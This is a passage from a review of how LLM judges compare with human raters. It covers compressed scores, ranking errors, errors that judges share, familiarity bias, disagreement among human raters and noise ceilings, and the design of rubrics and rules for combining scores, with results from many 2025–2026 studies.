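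On ELLIPSE, the judges also bunched their scores, but lower on the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch fitted a straight line that predicts a judge's level from the human label. The slopes for the LLM judges and Jev ran from 0.29 to 0.44, so when people placed an essay two levels higher, a judge placed it less than one level higher on average. Predicting one human rater's level from the other's gives a slope of 0.50, which is below 1 because raters disagree. Because the judges used a narrow range, the gap between their scores and the human labels varied with essay quality. Gemini scored the weakest group of essays 0.59 levels too low and the strongest group 1.09 levels too low.

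Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that model scores had a narrower spread than human scores in several Indian languages. They studied 15 base models and 27 versions with extra training, examples or calibration. These judges graded chatbot answers in two collections, one of medical advice and one of everyday questions about health, money and daily life. On medical advice the base models' scores had, on average, 44% of the human spread. On everyday questions the figure was 69% to 78%, depending on the criterion.

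A narrow spread of scores can make a judge more accurate. For a given correlation r with the human labels, squared error is smallest when the judge's spread is r times the human spread. A judge that can barely tell good texts from bad should therefore keep its scores close together, since a score far from the average is likely to be wrong. On everyday questions, the judges' scores for linguistic acceptability had 73% of a rater's spread but correlated with individual raters at only 0.207, so their spread was still too wide to minimise squared error.

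Possible causes of the narrow range of model scores include one digit dominating the ratings, which led G-Eval to use probability-weighted means, and a judge's uncertainty about the text. Widening the range doesn't by itself make a judge much better. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three open models on human labels for medical advice. In the best trained versions, the spread of scores rose from 32% to 107% of the human spread, but the average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.129. Most of the change that tracked the models' original scores was amplification, meaning that the ranking stayed much the same while the gaps between scores grew.

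In other cases a judge exaggerates the difference between texts. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code that is usually hard to read. A language model can rewrite this code with clear names and comments. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the usefulness of code before and after such a rewrite. A person who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs. Both preferred the rewritten code in nearly every pair, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77. But on a scale of 1 to 5, the person's average rose from 3.00 to 4.25, while the judge's rose from 1.30 to 4.75. The judge's increase was 2.8 times the person's.

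Most of the disagreement concerns the original code, which the judge scored 1.70 points lower than the person did. The sample was only 20 pairs, and the person was a volunteer with no reverse engineering experience, so an expert might agree more with the judge. Still, the case shows that two graders can agree that a change is an improvement but disagree widely about its size. A company using only the judge's scores could greatly overestimate a new tool's value.

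### Order

On ELLIPSE, Jev's scores were more than a level too low, but its ranking had an average correlation of 0.48 with the raters' mean, the same as one rater's with the other. Ranking errors are a separate problem, and often a more serious one on subjective tasks, because shifting or stretching the scale can't correct them.

Morabito and colleagues checked GPT-5 as a judge on 54 submissions for each of their three tasks. Three human raters scored each submission on the same criteria.

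| Task | Judge and average of three raters | One rater and another |
|---|---|---|
| Recreating a target image | 0.575 | 0.387 |
| Job application message | 0.171 | 0.280 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.156 | 0.226 |

The figures are Spearman rank correlations. GPT-5 did best on the image task, where it could compare the work with a target. On the two writing tasks, its correlations are too low to distinguish from zero with 54 submissions. The image task raises the judge's average over the three tasks to 0.301, close to the raters' 0.298. Morabito and colleagues emphasise these averages and conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but the image task provides little evidence about grading writing. The low agreement among raters supports their point that the writing tasks are subjective.

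Results for fiction are similar. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with people's scores on eleven subjective qualities of human-written stories. The rank correlation between them was above 0.30 only for elaboration, and for surprise it was 0.01. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that LLM judges tended to rate creative-writing plots as unoriginal, and that high scores for both logic and originality didn't reliably identify work that people considered creative.

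How closely a model judge agrees with experts on non-fiction can also depend on the criterion. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared a Qwen judge with experts on drafts of literature reviews. The judge's scores correlated at 0.552 with the experts' on whether a draft covered the expected papers. It did worse on whether the cited papers supported the claims, on structure and on suggestions for research. Checking for a known paper is closer to a factual task than judging the other criteria, which requires an opinion about the argument.

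Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether judges have a good sense of quality but use the scale unevenly. They replaced each judge's scores with the human distribution of scores while keeping the judge's order, so the answers it scored lowest received the lowest human scores, and so on up the scale. This corrects the level and spread of the scores, as well as any nonlinear use of the scale. The correlation with human scores changed by less than 0.01. Better use of the scale could therefore do very little for the correlation, because the main obstacle was how the judges ordered the answers.

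### Comparing a judge with one human rater

QWK gives a fuller picture of the study by Rao and Callison-Burch because it reflects the level, spread and order of the scores together. The judges here are the three LLM judges and Jev.

| Set | Two judges | Judge and human label | One rater and the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| FED-Turn | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED-Dialogue | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
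| HelpSteer2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| LFQA | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| USR-Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR-PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On four of the six sets with figures for individual raters, the judges agreed with the human label better than a rater agreed with the others. This comparison favors the judges, so it doesn't show that they are better than people. With three raters, the judge is compared with the average of all three ratings, but each rater is compared with the average of only the other two. Averaging more ratings removes more of the raters' individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match.

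This advantage can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, one criterion for everyday questions was task quality, meaning whether an answer met requirements that raters could check. On this criterion, the judges' correlation with individual raters was 0.418, below the 0.474 between one rater and another. Their correlation with the average of all three raters was 0.519, which made them appear better than people. When Mukherjee and colleagues held out one rater and compared both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two, the average judge again did worse than the rater. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) likewise finds that when raters disagree, comparing judges with a combined human label often makes the judges look as good as people or better. The table of GPT-5's results above has the same bias, so its low figures on the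 writing tasks are, if anything, too high.

How closely a model's scores match human scores also depends on who the human raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores for the same summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' scores and 0.04 with crowdworkers' scores.

### Errors that judges share

On every graded set in the table, two judges agreed with each other more than either typically agreed with the human label. This alone is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. If all the judges are a level too strict, they will agree with each other but not with the label. Noise in the human labels also lowers the judges' agreement with them without affecting agreement between judges.

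Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's twelve most confident errors on each graded set, 84 in all, and checked how the three LLM judges had scored the same items. Of the judges' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) gave the same wrong level as Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated that 50.3% would have matched if the judges erred independently, based on how often each judge gave that wrong level to other texts with the same criterion and human label. This estimate allows for a shared tendency to score too low.

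The 96.0% applies only to Jev's most confident errors. Over all of Jev's errors, the share repeated was 8.6 points higher than expected on ELLIPSE and 18.8 to 34.2 points higher on the other graded sets. Of the 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed, so the judges may have repeated an opinion that some people held rather than a clear error. The result was similar but weaker for the Decider's most confident errors, of which 86.5% were repeated, compared with an expected 47.9%.

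More reasoning and more expensive models did not remove the pattern.

| LLM judges | Repeated Jev's confident errors | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Whole rubric in one request | 96.8% | 50.7% |
| High reasoning effort | 97.2% | 51.2% |
| Higher-priced models | 94.8% | 52.0% |

In all four runs, the LLM judges and Jev were stricter than people on six of the seven sets, and on all seven they agreed with one another more than with the labels. The test of stronger models is limited because it used each company's next price tier rather than its top models, and two of the three higher-priced models were older than the cheap ones they replaced.

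Similar training is one likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), cited by Rao and Callison-Burch, found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Some models also learn directly from others. For example, the Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model closely related to Luna to label artificial examples.

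Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern without using Jev or its errors. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation was 0.356 between judges and 0.357 between raters, but only 0.207 between a judge and a rater. On whether answers contained hallucinations (made-up claims), the correlations were 0.349 between judges, 0.364 between raters and 0.239 between a judge and a rater. Someone who took agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy would think them as reliable as people. On task quality, judges agreed with raters much more closely, at 88% of the level of agreement among raters.

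Averaging the scores of a panel of judges reduces errors that differ from judge to judge but keeps the ones they share, which limits what the panel can achieve. The next table gives approximate correlations with the average of two raters, calculated from the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report (the cosine of the angle is the correlation). The fourth column shows their projection for an unlimited number of similar judges.

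| Criterion | One judge | Five judges averaged | Unlimited judges | One held-out rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging judges' scores helped on every criterion, and on task quality two judges were enough to outperform a single human rater. On the two criteria that the paper calls subjective, even an unlimited panel is projected to do worse than one person. The remaining gap for hallucinations is tiny, and a projection from five judges can't establish that no panel would close it. The evidence is stronger that nearly all the benefit comes from the first few judges. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried panels and found none significantly more accurate than its best member.

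### Length, polish, familiarity and a model's own writing

Some of the shared errors may come from features that model judges reward more than people do. The 2023 MT-Bench paper reported that judges favoured longer answers and their own answers. The models it tested are now more than three years old, and newer tests give mixed support for these findings.

Recent evidence on whether LLM judges favour longer texts is indirect. Rao and Callison-Burch divided each graded set into four groups by length and found no consistent relation between length and Jev's accuracy. That doesn't show whether a judge gives extra credit for length, because a judge that overrates long texts and underrates short ones equally often could be equally accurate on both. The LLM judges and Jev can recognise verbosity. On HelpSteer2, they agreed with people far better on the amount of detail in a reply (QWK 0.58 to 0.69)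 than on any other criterion (at most 0.33). A direct test would be to pad a text without improving it and check whether its quality score rises.

Recent tests have found little sign that judges favour their own model family. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, two of the three models that wrote the medical advice also served as judges. After adjusting for question difficulty and the human scores, judges from the writer's family rated its answers about the same as other judges did, differing by at most 0.035 standard deviations. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5 overrated work made with GPT models by 0.18 points more than work made with Claude models, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). People also helped produce that work, so it is a weak test of whether GPT-5 prefers its own writing.

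A preference for familiar text could explain why early studies found self-preference and later ones often don't. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier research in which judges recognised and favoured their own output, and later research that linked the preference to how familiar the text was, not only to which model family wrote it. Text is usually considered familiar to a model if the model assigns a high probability to its words. This includes the model's own writing and text by other models trained on similar material. As models' writing becomes more alike, a judge may favour model-written text over human text without favouring text from its own family.

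The literature reviews in *LitReview Arena* fit this explanation. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but the Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. A gap that wide means a human draft would almost never win a head-to-head comparison. GPT-5.2 comes from a different company, so the judge was not favouring a model from its own family. The paper suggests that the judge mistook the fluency typical of language models for quality, though it didn't test this by changing a draft's style while keeping its content.

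The comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues could not detect a general preference for machine-written prose, because language models wrote all the medical answers and the study compared judges only with one another. If every judge has this preference, judges from the same model family as the writer will look no more biased than the rest. The decompiler study has a related problem, because a Claude model judged another Claude model's rewrite of the code, which was also more polished and better commented than the original. The rewrite's high score could reflect familiarity, polish or a real improvement, though the human rating suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

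## Disagreement among human raters

Human labels contain measurement error. On ELLIPSE, two trained raters gave the same level only about half the time, so an essay's label depends partly on who graded it. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) treats each rating as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average rating a text would get from the whole population of possible raters, so it depends on the population as well as the text. The same summary can therefore have different true scores for experts and crowdworkers.

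### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are slips, where a tired or careless rater misreads a sentence and would give a different score on another day. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline abnormality, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

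Raters also use the scale differently. In *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional raters scored users' satisfaction with IT-help chats from 1 to 4, and their score distributions differed greatly. Each rated only about 31 randomly assigned chats, so chance explains some of the variation.

Raters can also differ in how they weight the criteria, in their values, and in their expertise. One reader may want a short answer and another more detail, and a doctor may notice a dangerous error that other readers miss.

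Suppose three people rate two news summaries from 1 to 5. Summary X is accurate but hard to follow, while summary Y reads well but gets the main event wrong.

| Rater | Cares mostly about | Summary X | Summary Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accuracy | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | Clarity | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | Accuracy, but never gives a 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Every rater scored the two summaries at least three points apart, and nobody gave either one a 2 or a 3, but the averages make both look mediocre, with X one point better. A judge that scored them 3.3 and 2.3 would match the averages exactly but miss the individual ratings by 1.7 points on average. If another rater like Ana replaced Ben, the averages would become 4.7 and 1.0.

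These six ratings aren't enough to tell why the raters disagree. Ben's 1 for summary X could also be a slip, and asking him to rate it again would help rule that out. Ratings of many more texts would show Carla's reluctance to give a 5, and separate scores for accuracy and clarity would show how each rater weights them. The cause matters because adding raters cancels out slips, and correcting for each rater's habits in using the scale can remove their effect, but neither resolves a difference in what Ana and Ben want from a summary.

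### The noise ceiling

Errors in the labels limit how well any judge can correlate with them. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of their variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(true scores) ÷ (Var(true scores) + Var(errors))

highest possible correlation = √reliability

A perfect judge would always return the true score. If the errors in the human labels are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance between the judge's scores and the labels is Var(true scores). Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, SD(true scores) ÷ SD(labels), which is the square root of the labels' reliability.

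Nobody can observe true scores, but if raters' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between two raters estimates the reliability of a single rating. If that correlation is 0.50, the errors vary as much as the true scores do. Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance, which raises the reliability to 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. A judge that always gave the true score would then have a correlation of √0.67, or 0.82, with the averaged rating.

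| Raters averaged in the label | Reliability | Perfect judge | One further rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the expected correlation between the label and a rater who did not contribute to it, which is √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the label). Uto proposes this as the target for a system that replaces one human rater. It is higher than the usual target, agreement between two raters. On ELLIPSE, Jev's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the average of two raters. This equals the raters' correlation with each other but is below the 0.56 or so that these formulas predict for a third rater. A perfect judge would reach about 0.81. Both predictions are rough because the 0.48 is a rank correlation.

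The gap between typical human agreement and the ceiling can be large. Uto simulated two raters grading 1,000 essays from 0 to 10. At the highest noise level, the raters' QWK with each other was 0.48, while the true scores had a QWK of 0.80 with the raters' rounded average. In a test of spoken English, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) found that averaging 80 raters' scores gave fluency labels a reliability of 0.979 and a ceiling of 0.99. A single trained rater's scores correlated with that average at only 0.62.

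Labels can be wrong even when the ceiling is high. If most raters make the same mistake, as when two of three LFQA raters accepted a false claim about SD cards, the mistake becomes part of the "true" score. The ceiling also varies with the data, because raters disagree more about some texts than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives an estimate of the ceiling that allows for this.

### Why a judge can beat a rater at predicting the average

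A judge can agree with the average of human ratings more closely than another human rater does without understanding the text any better. Suppose essay length correlates at 0.75 with the true score. A program that grades only by length would then correlate at 0.75 × 0.82, or 0.61, with the average of two raters in the table above, while a further rater would correlate at 0.58. Although the rater reads and understands each essay, personal preferences and slips add noise to the rater's scores that the program's scores don't have. The program's advantage would disappear once students learned to pad their essays.

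Borgohain and Mariathas discuss an earlier medical study in which a panel of LLM judges had an agreement of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between one clinician and another. They think the difference probably reflects the models' greater consistency, not better medical judgment.

### Physicians and the HealthBench grader

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, includes yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians on whether chatbot replies meet particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions, covering 29,511 cases in which physicians applied one criterion to one reply. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The share on which some physicians would disagree is higher than this, because most cases had only two physicians, who would agree by chance half the time on a question that divides the profession evenly.

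Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the decisions, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as disagreement specific to each case, but this overstates the disagreement because that share also includes real differences between good and bad replies.

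Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They split on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Clearer test questions could therefore remove some disagreement, although these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. For each label, "met" or "not met", F1 combines the share of cases with that label that the grader identifies and the share of its uses of the label that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

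Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1 scored only 0.709 as a grader largely because physicians disagreed with each other, not because the model was weak. A rough calculation from their totals suggests that it could have done better. With two physicians per case and all criteria pooled, a grader that matched every unanimous verdict and answered "not met" on every split would score about 0.86. One physician scored against the other would get about 0.68, slightly below GPT-4.1.

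Newer models also make errors that physicians' disagreement doesn't explain. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a panel of five models on HealthBench cases with a clear physician majority. Leaving out ties should make the task easier, yet the panel's macro F1 was between 0.619 and 0.689 across six versions of the instructions. The models ran on minimal or low reasoning settings and graded a different sample, so these scores don't show that they are worse graders than GPT-4.1.

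### Narrow questions can be hard too

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on the assumption that people agree more on narrow questions than on overall quality. The study examined 631 German students' answers to economics and medical tasks, which two to five trained raters had scored on detailed criteria. The table shows the raters' agreement on the economics tasks, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

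| Task | Clear conclusion (yes or no) | Number of arguments | Coherence | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy nudges | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Pilot strike | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Relocating a startup | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Wind park | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Baumartz and colleagues averaged each rater's criterion scores to get an overall score, without asking for a separate overall rating. They conclude from these averages that the raters agreed more on a holistic assessment than on the criteria. But averaging can hide disagreement. If one rater answers yes to only the first three of five questions and another answers yes to only the last three, they disagree on four questions but have the same average. The result therefore doesn't show that raters would agree more if they gave one overall rating.

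Raters sometimes agree poorly even on narrow questions. On the nudging task, they judged yes or no whether each answer reached a clear conclusion, and they were unanimous for only 29% of answers. One rater seems to have caused much of the disagreement by applying a different standard. Agreement was far higher on some of the medical criteria, with an alpha as high as 0.97 on whether an answer to the breathing task listed a particular measure for acute care. Raters can check for a named measure by looking for it in the text, but they need a shared threshold to judge whether a conclusion is clear.

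Low human agreement also makes it easier for a model to pass as a substitute. For 91 of 103 measures, Baumartz and colleagues found a model and prompt that could replace a rater without lowering the group's agreement. For 90 measures, they found a combination that passed the alternative annotator test, a statistical check on whether a model can stand in for human raters. These counts are based on the best of dozens of model and prompt combinations for each measure, so a combination chosen in advance would probably do worse.

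### Average, distribution or individual rater

Researchers disagree about what a judge should predict when raters differ. The simplest choice is the average. Uto defends it by arguing that if raters' errors are independent and centred on zero, their average approaches the true score as the number of raters grows, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict that score. Averaging suits a school that must give each essay one mark, but it hides disagreements like the one between Ana and Ben.

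Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that taking the majority's answer as correct causes a different problem when testing probability calibration. Suppose 60% of people would pass each of a hundred summaries, and a judge gives each a 0.6 probability of passing. These probabilities match human opinion exactly. But the majority label is always "pass", so the judge's more probable answer is counted as right 100% of the time at 60% confidence, and the usual measure gives a calibration error of 0.40. To remove the error, the judge would have to give every summary a probability of 1, even though 40% of people would fail it.

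Baan and colleagues confirmed this on pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled by whether the second followed from the first. A predictor that returned the exact human percentages had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. A standard correction cut the model's error to 0.03, yet the average distance between its probabilities and the human percentages fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. They therefore propose comparing a model's probabilities with the share of people who choose each label for each text. This keeps the disagreement visible but requires many ratings per text, and most datasets have only a few.

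Even a full distribution of ratings can hide what people think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that one rater may find several ratings reasonable. If two people both think that a comment could count as toxic or not, but the form allows only one answer, one may tick "yes" and the other "no", so they appear to disagree although they hold the same view. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the ticked answers alone cannot show which options each rater considered reasonable, unless the form has a separate answer for every combination of reasonable options. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable.

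Whether raters give one answer or several can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models on a toxicity task. Using single answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh. When they allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. The researchers had no human data with several answers per rater, so they simulated it from the single answers under a range of assumptions. The experiment shows how misleading single answers could be, but not how often they mislead in practice.

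Hashemi and colleagues instead predict each rater's scores, using a network with some weights specific to each rater. They argue that a judge that gives each text a single score cannot match people who use the scale differently or want different things. Researchers can also combine individual predictions into a distribution or an average for any group, but they can't recover individual opinions from an average. Every rater, including each new one, must first label enough texts for the model to learn their habits. The model can also learn a rater's prejudices, such as marking down a dialect, so someone still has to decide whose ratings should count.

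## Splitting quality into separate criteria

A single rating prompt does not specify how much a factual error should lower the score of a well-written summary. A rubric can specify this in advance by naming the criteria, describing what each score means and setting a rule for combining the scores. These choices can make the model a better or worse judge even before anyone fits its scores to human labels.

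### Writing the criteria

Criteria can be the same for every text or specific to one. "Covers the main event" applies to any news summary, while "mentions that the minister resigned" applies only to summaries of one article. Specific criteria leave the judge less to interpret, but someone has to write a new list for every article, and the list may omit something important.

Yes-or-no checks suit facts such as the resignation. Clarity comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no check can fail both a slightly awkward summary and an unreadable one. A graded scale can separate the two, though adding more levels doesn't always help. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared scales of three, five and seven points for chat replies. Five points gave modestly more reliable scores than three, but seven brought no regular improvement and sometimes made the scores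 less reliable. More detailed criteria also made the scores more consistent. Reliability here means the judge's consistency, so these results don't show how well it agrees with people.

A judge may not fully follow the descriptions of the levels. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) kept the descriptions but reversed their numbers, so the best description had the lowest number, and then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same scores as before, apart from normal variation between runs. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the original scores better than a repeat run with the original numbering did. The paper concludes that the numbers influence the judges.

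The designer must also choose whether to send the whole rubric in one request or each criterion in a separate request. Separate requests cost more, but the cost doesn't rise in proportion to their number. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, using separate requests raised the cost by about 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a judge applies the accuracy, coverage and clarity rubric from the first section to three summaries of a murder trial.

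| Summary | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P names the wrong man as the killer and gives the wrong motive | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Q is correct and complete but has several clumsy sentences | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 2 |
| R is mediocre throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Averaging the scores ranks P above R, although no newspaper could print P. Taking the lowest score ranks P last, but it also ranks R above Q, which needs only light editing.

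The minimum is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a flawless summary deserves a 5 on every criterion, but the judge has an independent 10% chance of scoring it lower on each one. The minimum rule then marks down 27% of flawless summaries with three criteria and 65% with ten. Averaging would also lower their scores, but each mistake would have a smaller effect.

Weighting the criteria only partly solves the problem. If accuracy has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest, P scores 5 − 4w, which is below R's 3 only if w is more than 0.5. But a weight that large also lets accuracy make up for almost everything else. At w = 0.6, an accurate summary with a 1 for both coverage and clarity scores 3.4 and also beats R.

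A conditional rule can do this. The software could average the three scores but fail any summary with an accuracy score of 1, which gives Q a 4.0, R a 3.0 and P a fail. However, a good summary would fail if the grader gave it a 1 for accuracy by mistake. The rule also needs a well-written accuracy criterion. The one in this rubric counts errors regardless of how serious they are, so a summary whose only error is the killer's name would get a 3 and pass.

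*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varies its scoring rule with the task. For high-risk tasks, it subtracts 0.3 for a moderate violation and 0.5 for a critical one. For tasks that support a decision, it gives criteria about practical usefulness five times the usual weight. On financial research reports, these task-specific rules agreed with a human reference ranking no better than plain yes-or-no scoring did, with a rank correlation of 0.883 for both.

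Another approach, Pareto dominance, uses no weights. One text beats another only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. None of the three summaries dominates another, so the rule leaves them unranked. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* to compare human raters' criterion scores with human overall scores on three essay tasks. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was between 0.59 and 0.68. Different raters gave the two sets of scores under somewhat different rubrics, which explains part of the disagreement. On a set of chatbot replies to instructions, the same experts gave an overall score and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, but the share of "yes" answers still had a correlation of only about 0.54 with the overall score. Even perfect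 criterion scores may therefore predict people's overall ratings poorly if the rule for combining them is wrong. Weights can also be learned from human labels, as in LLM-Rubric.

### The case for splitting

An editor can see what is wrong with summary P from separate scores of 1, 5 and 5, but not from a single score of 3.7. A writer who disagrees can challenge the accuracy score without disputing the rest. The people running the judge can also see which of its scores differ from those of human raters, as with the very strict grammar scores on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. If they later decide to give accuracy more weight, they can recombine the existing scores without running the judge again.

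Narrow criteria may also be easier to apply. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), LLM judges agreed with one another fairly well on whether a reply to a request about violence was a refusal, but much less on how culturally sensitive it was. Cultural sensitivity requires more interpretation than refusal, which is visible in the text. Splitting quality into vague criteria may therefore gain little.

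Some evidence suggests that splitting helps small models. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) used Llama-3-8B to grade how relevant passages were to a search query on several criteria. Among the entries in a shared task, its grades produced the ranking of search systems with the highest Spearman correlation to the ranking from human judgments. But a ranking of systems averages over many passages, so this result is weak evidence that individual scores are accurate. The entries also differed in other ways, so splitting relevance into criteria may not explain the result.

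A judge's reasons can also contradict its score. Han and Kim tested a HealthBench criterion that a medical reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Given a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply should fail, but then returned "true", meaning that it met the criterion. The mistake was visible because the model had written out its reason. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, without an explanation. The criterion is negative, so a judge that finds questions must answer "false", which is easy to get backwards.

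### Adding a scoring guide to a bare request

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compares two kinds of prompt for grading essays with five open models. One gives only the scale and, where there are several criteria, their names. The other adds the full description of every level.

The full guide raised all five models' agreement with human scores on ASAP 2.0, a set of 24,728 school essays with one overall score each. Llama-3.1-70B's QWK rose from 0.533 to 0.601, and its offset from human scores went from −0.39 to −0.05 on the six-point scale. At least part of the gain therefore came from correcting the model's strictness, and a simple shift fitted to human labels might have achieved much of the same gain.

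The descriptions usually hurt when the judge scored several criteria. For Llama-3.1-70B, they lowered QWK from 0.321 to 0.235 on the six ELLIPSE criteria and from 0.414 to 0.394 on the three in DREsS, another set of essays by English learners. Across both sets, names alone did better in seven of ten comparisons, the full guide did better in two, and one was a tie. On ELLIPSE, the guide made Llama-3.1-70B even stricter, with an offset of −0.83 instead of −0.66. This fits the suggestion that judges apply phrases such as "native-like facility" more literally than raters do. The judges also received all the descriptions in one request, so the experiment doesn't show whether a description would hurt if each criterion had its own request.

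### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared a one-call rubric with four more elaborate methods:

- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric with more structure, rules and examples.
- List of items checks each required item in a separate yes-or-no request and adds up the results.
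- Criteria decomposition has a model turn the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, whose weighted scores make up the total.
- DSPy, a program for optimising prompts, searches for wording that reduces the grading error.

They tried these methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded texts: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), chatbot replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers to specialist biology questions (BioTAQ), and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows the average distance from the experts' score, normalised so that different scales are comparable. The first number in each cell is for the one-call rubric. The second is for the split version, which was criteria decomposition on PERSUADE and HarmBench and the list of items on BioTAQ and TwistDNA.

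| Model | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 / 0.180 | 0.133 / 0.387 | 0.263 / 0.155 | 0.060 / 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.038 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 / 0.142 | 0.114 / 0.218 | 0.152 / 0.136 | 0.041 / 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 / 0.155 | 0.105 / 0.196 | 0.131 / 0.146 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 / 0.167 | 0.146 / 0.251 | 0.175 / 0.148 | 0.105 / 0.131 |

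The one-call rubric had a smaller error than separate requests in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three exceptions are all on BioTAQ, where the smaller models did better with separate requests and the two larger ones did worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. The evidence for this is weak because there are only 48 answers, and only Haiku's improvement is large compared with the uncertainty. Dev and colleagues recommend the one-call rubric as the default.

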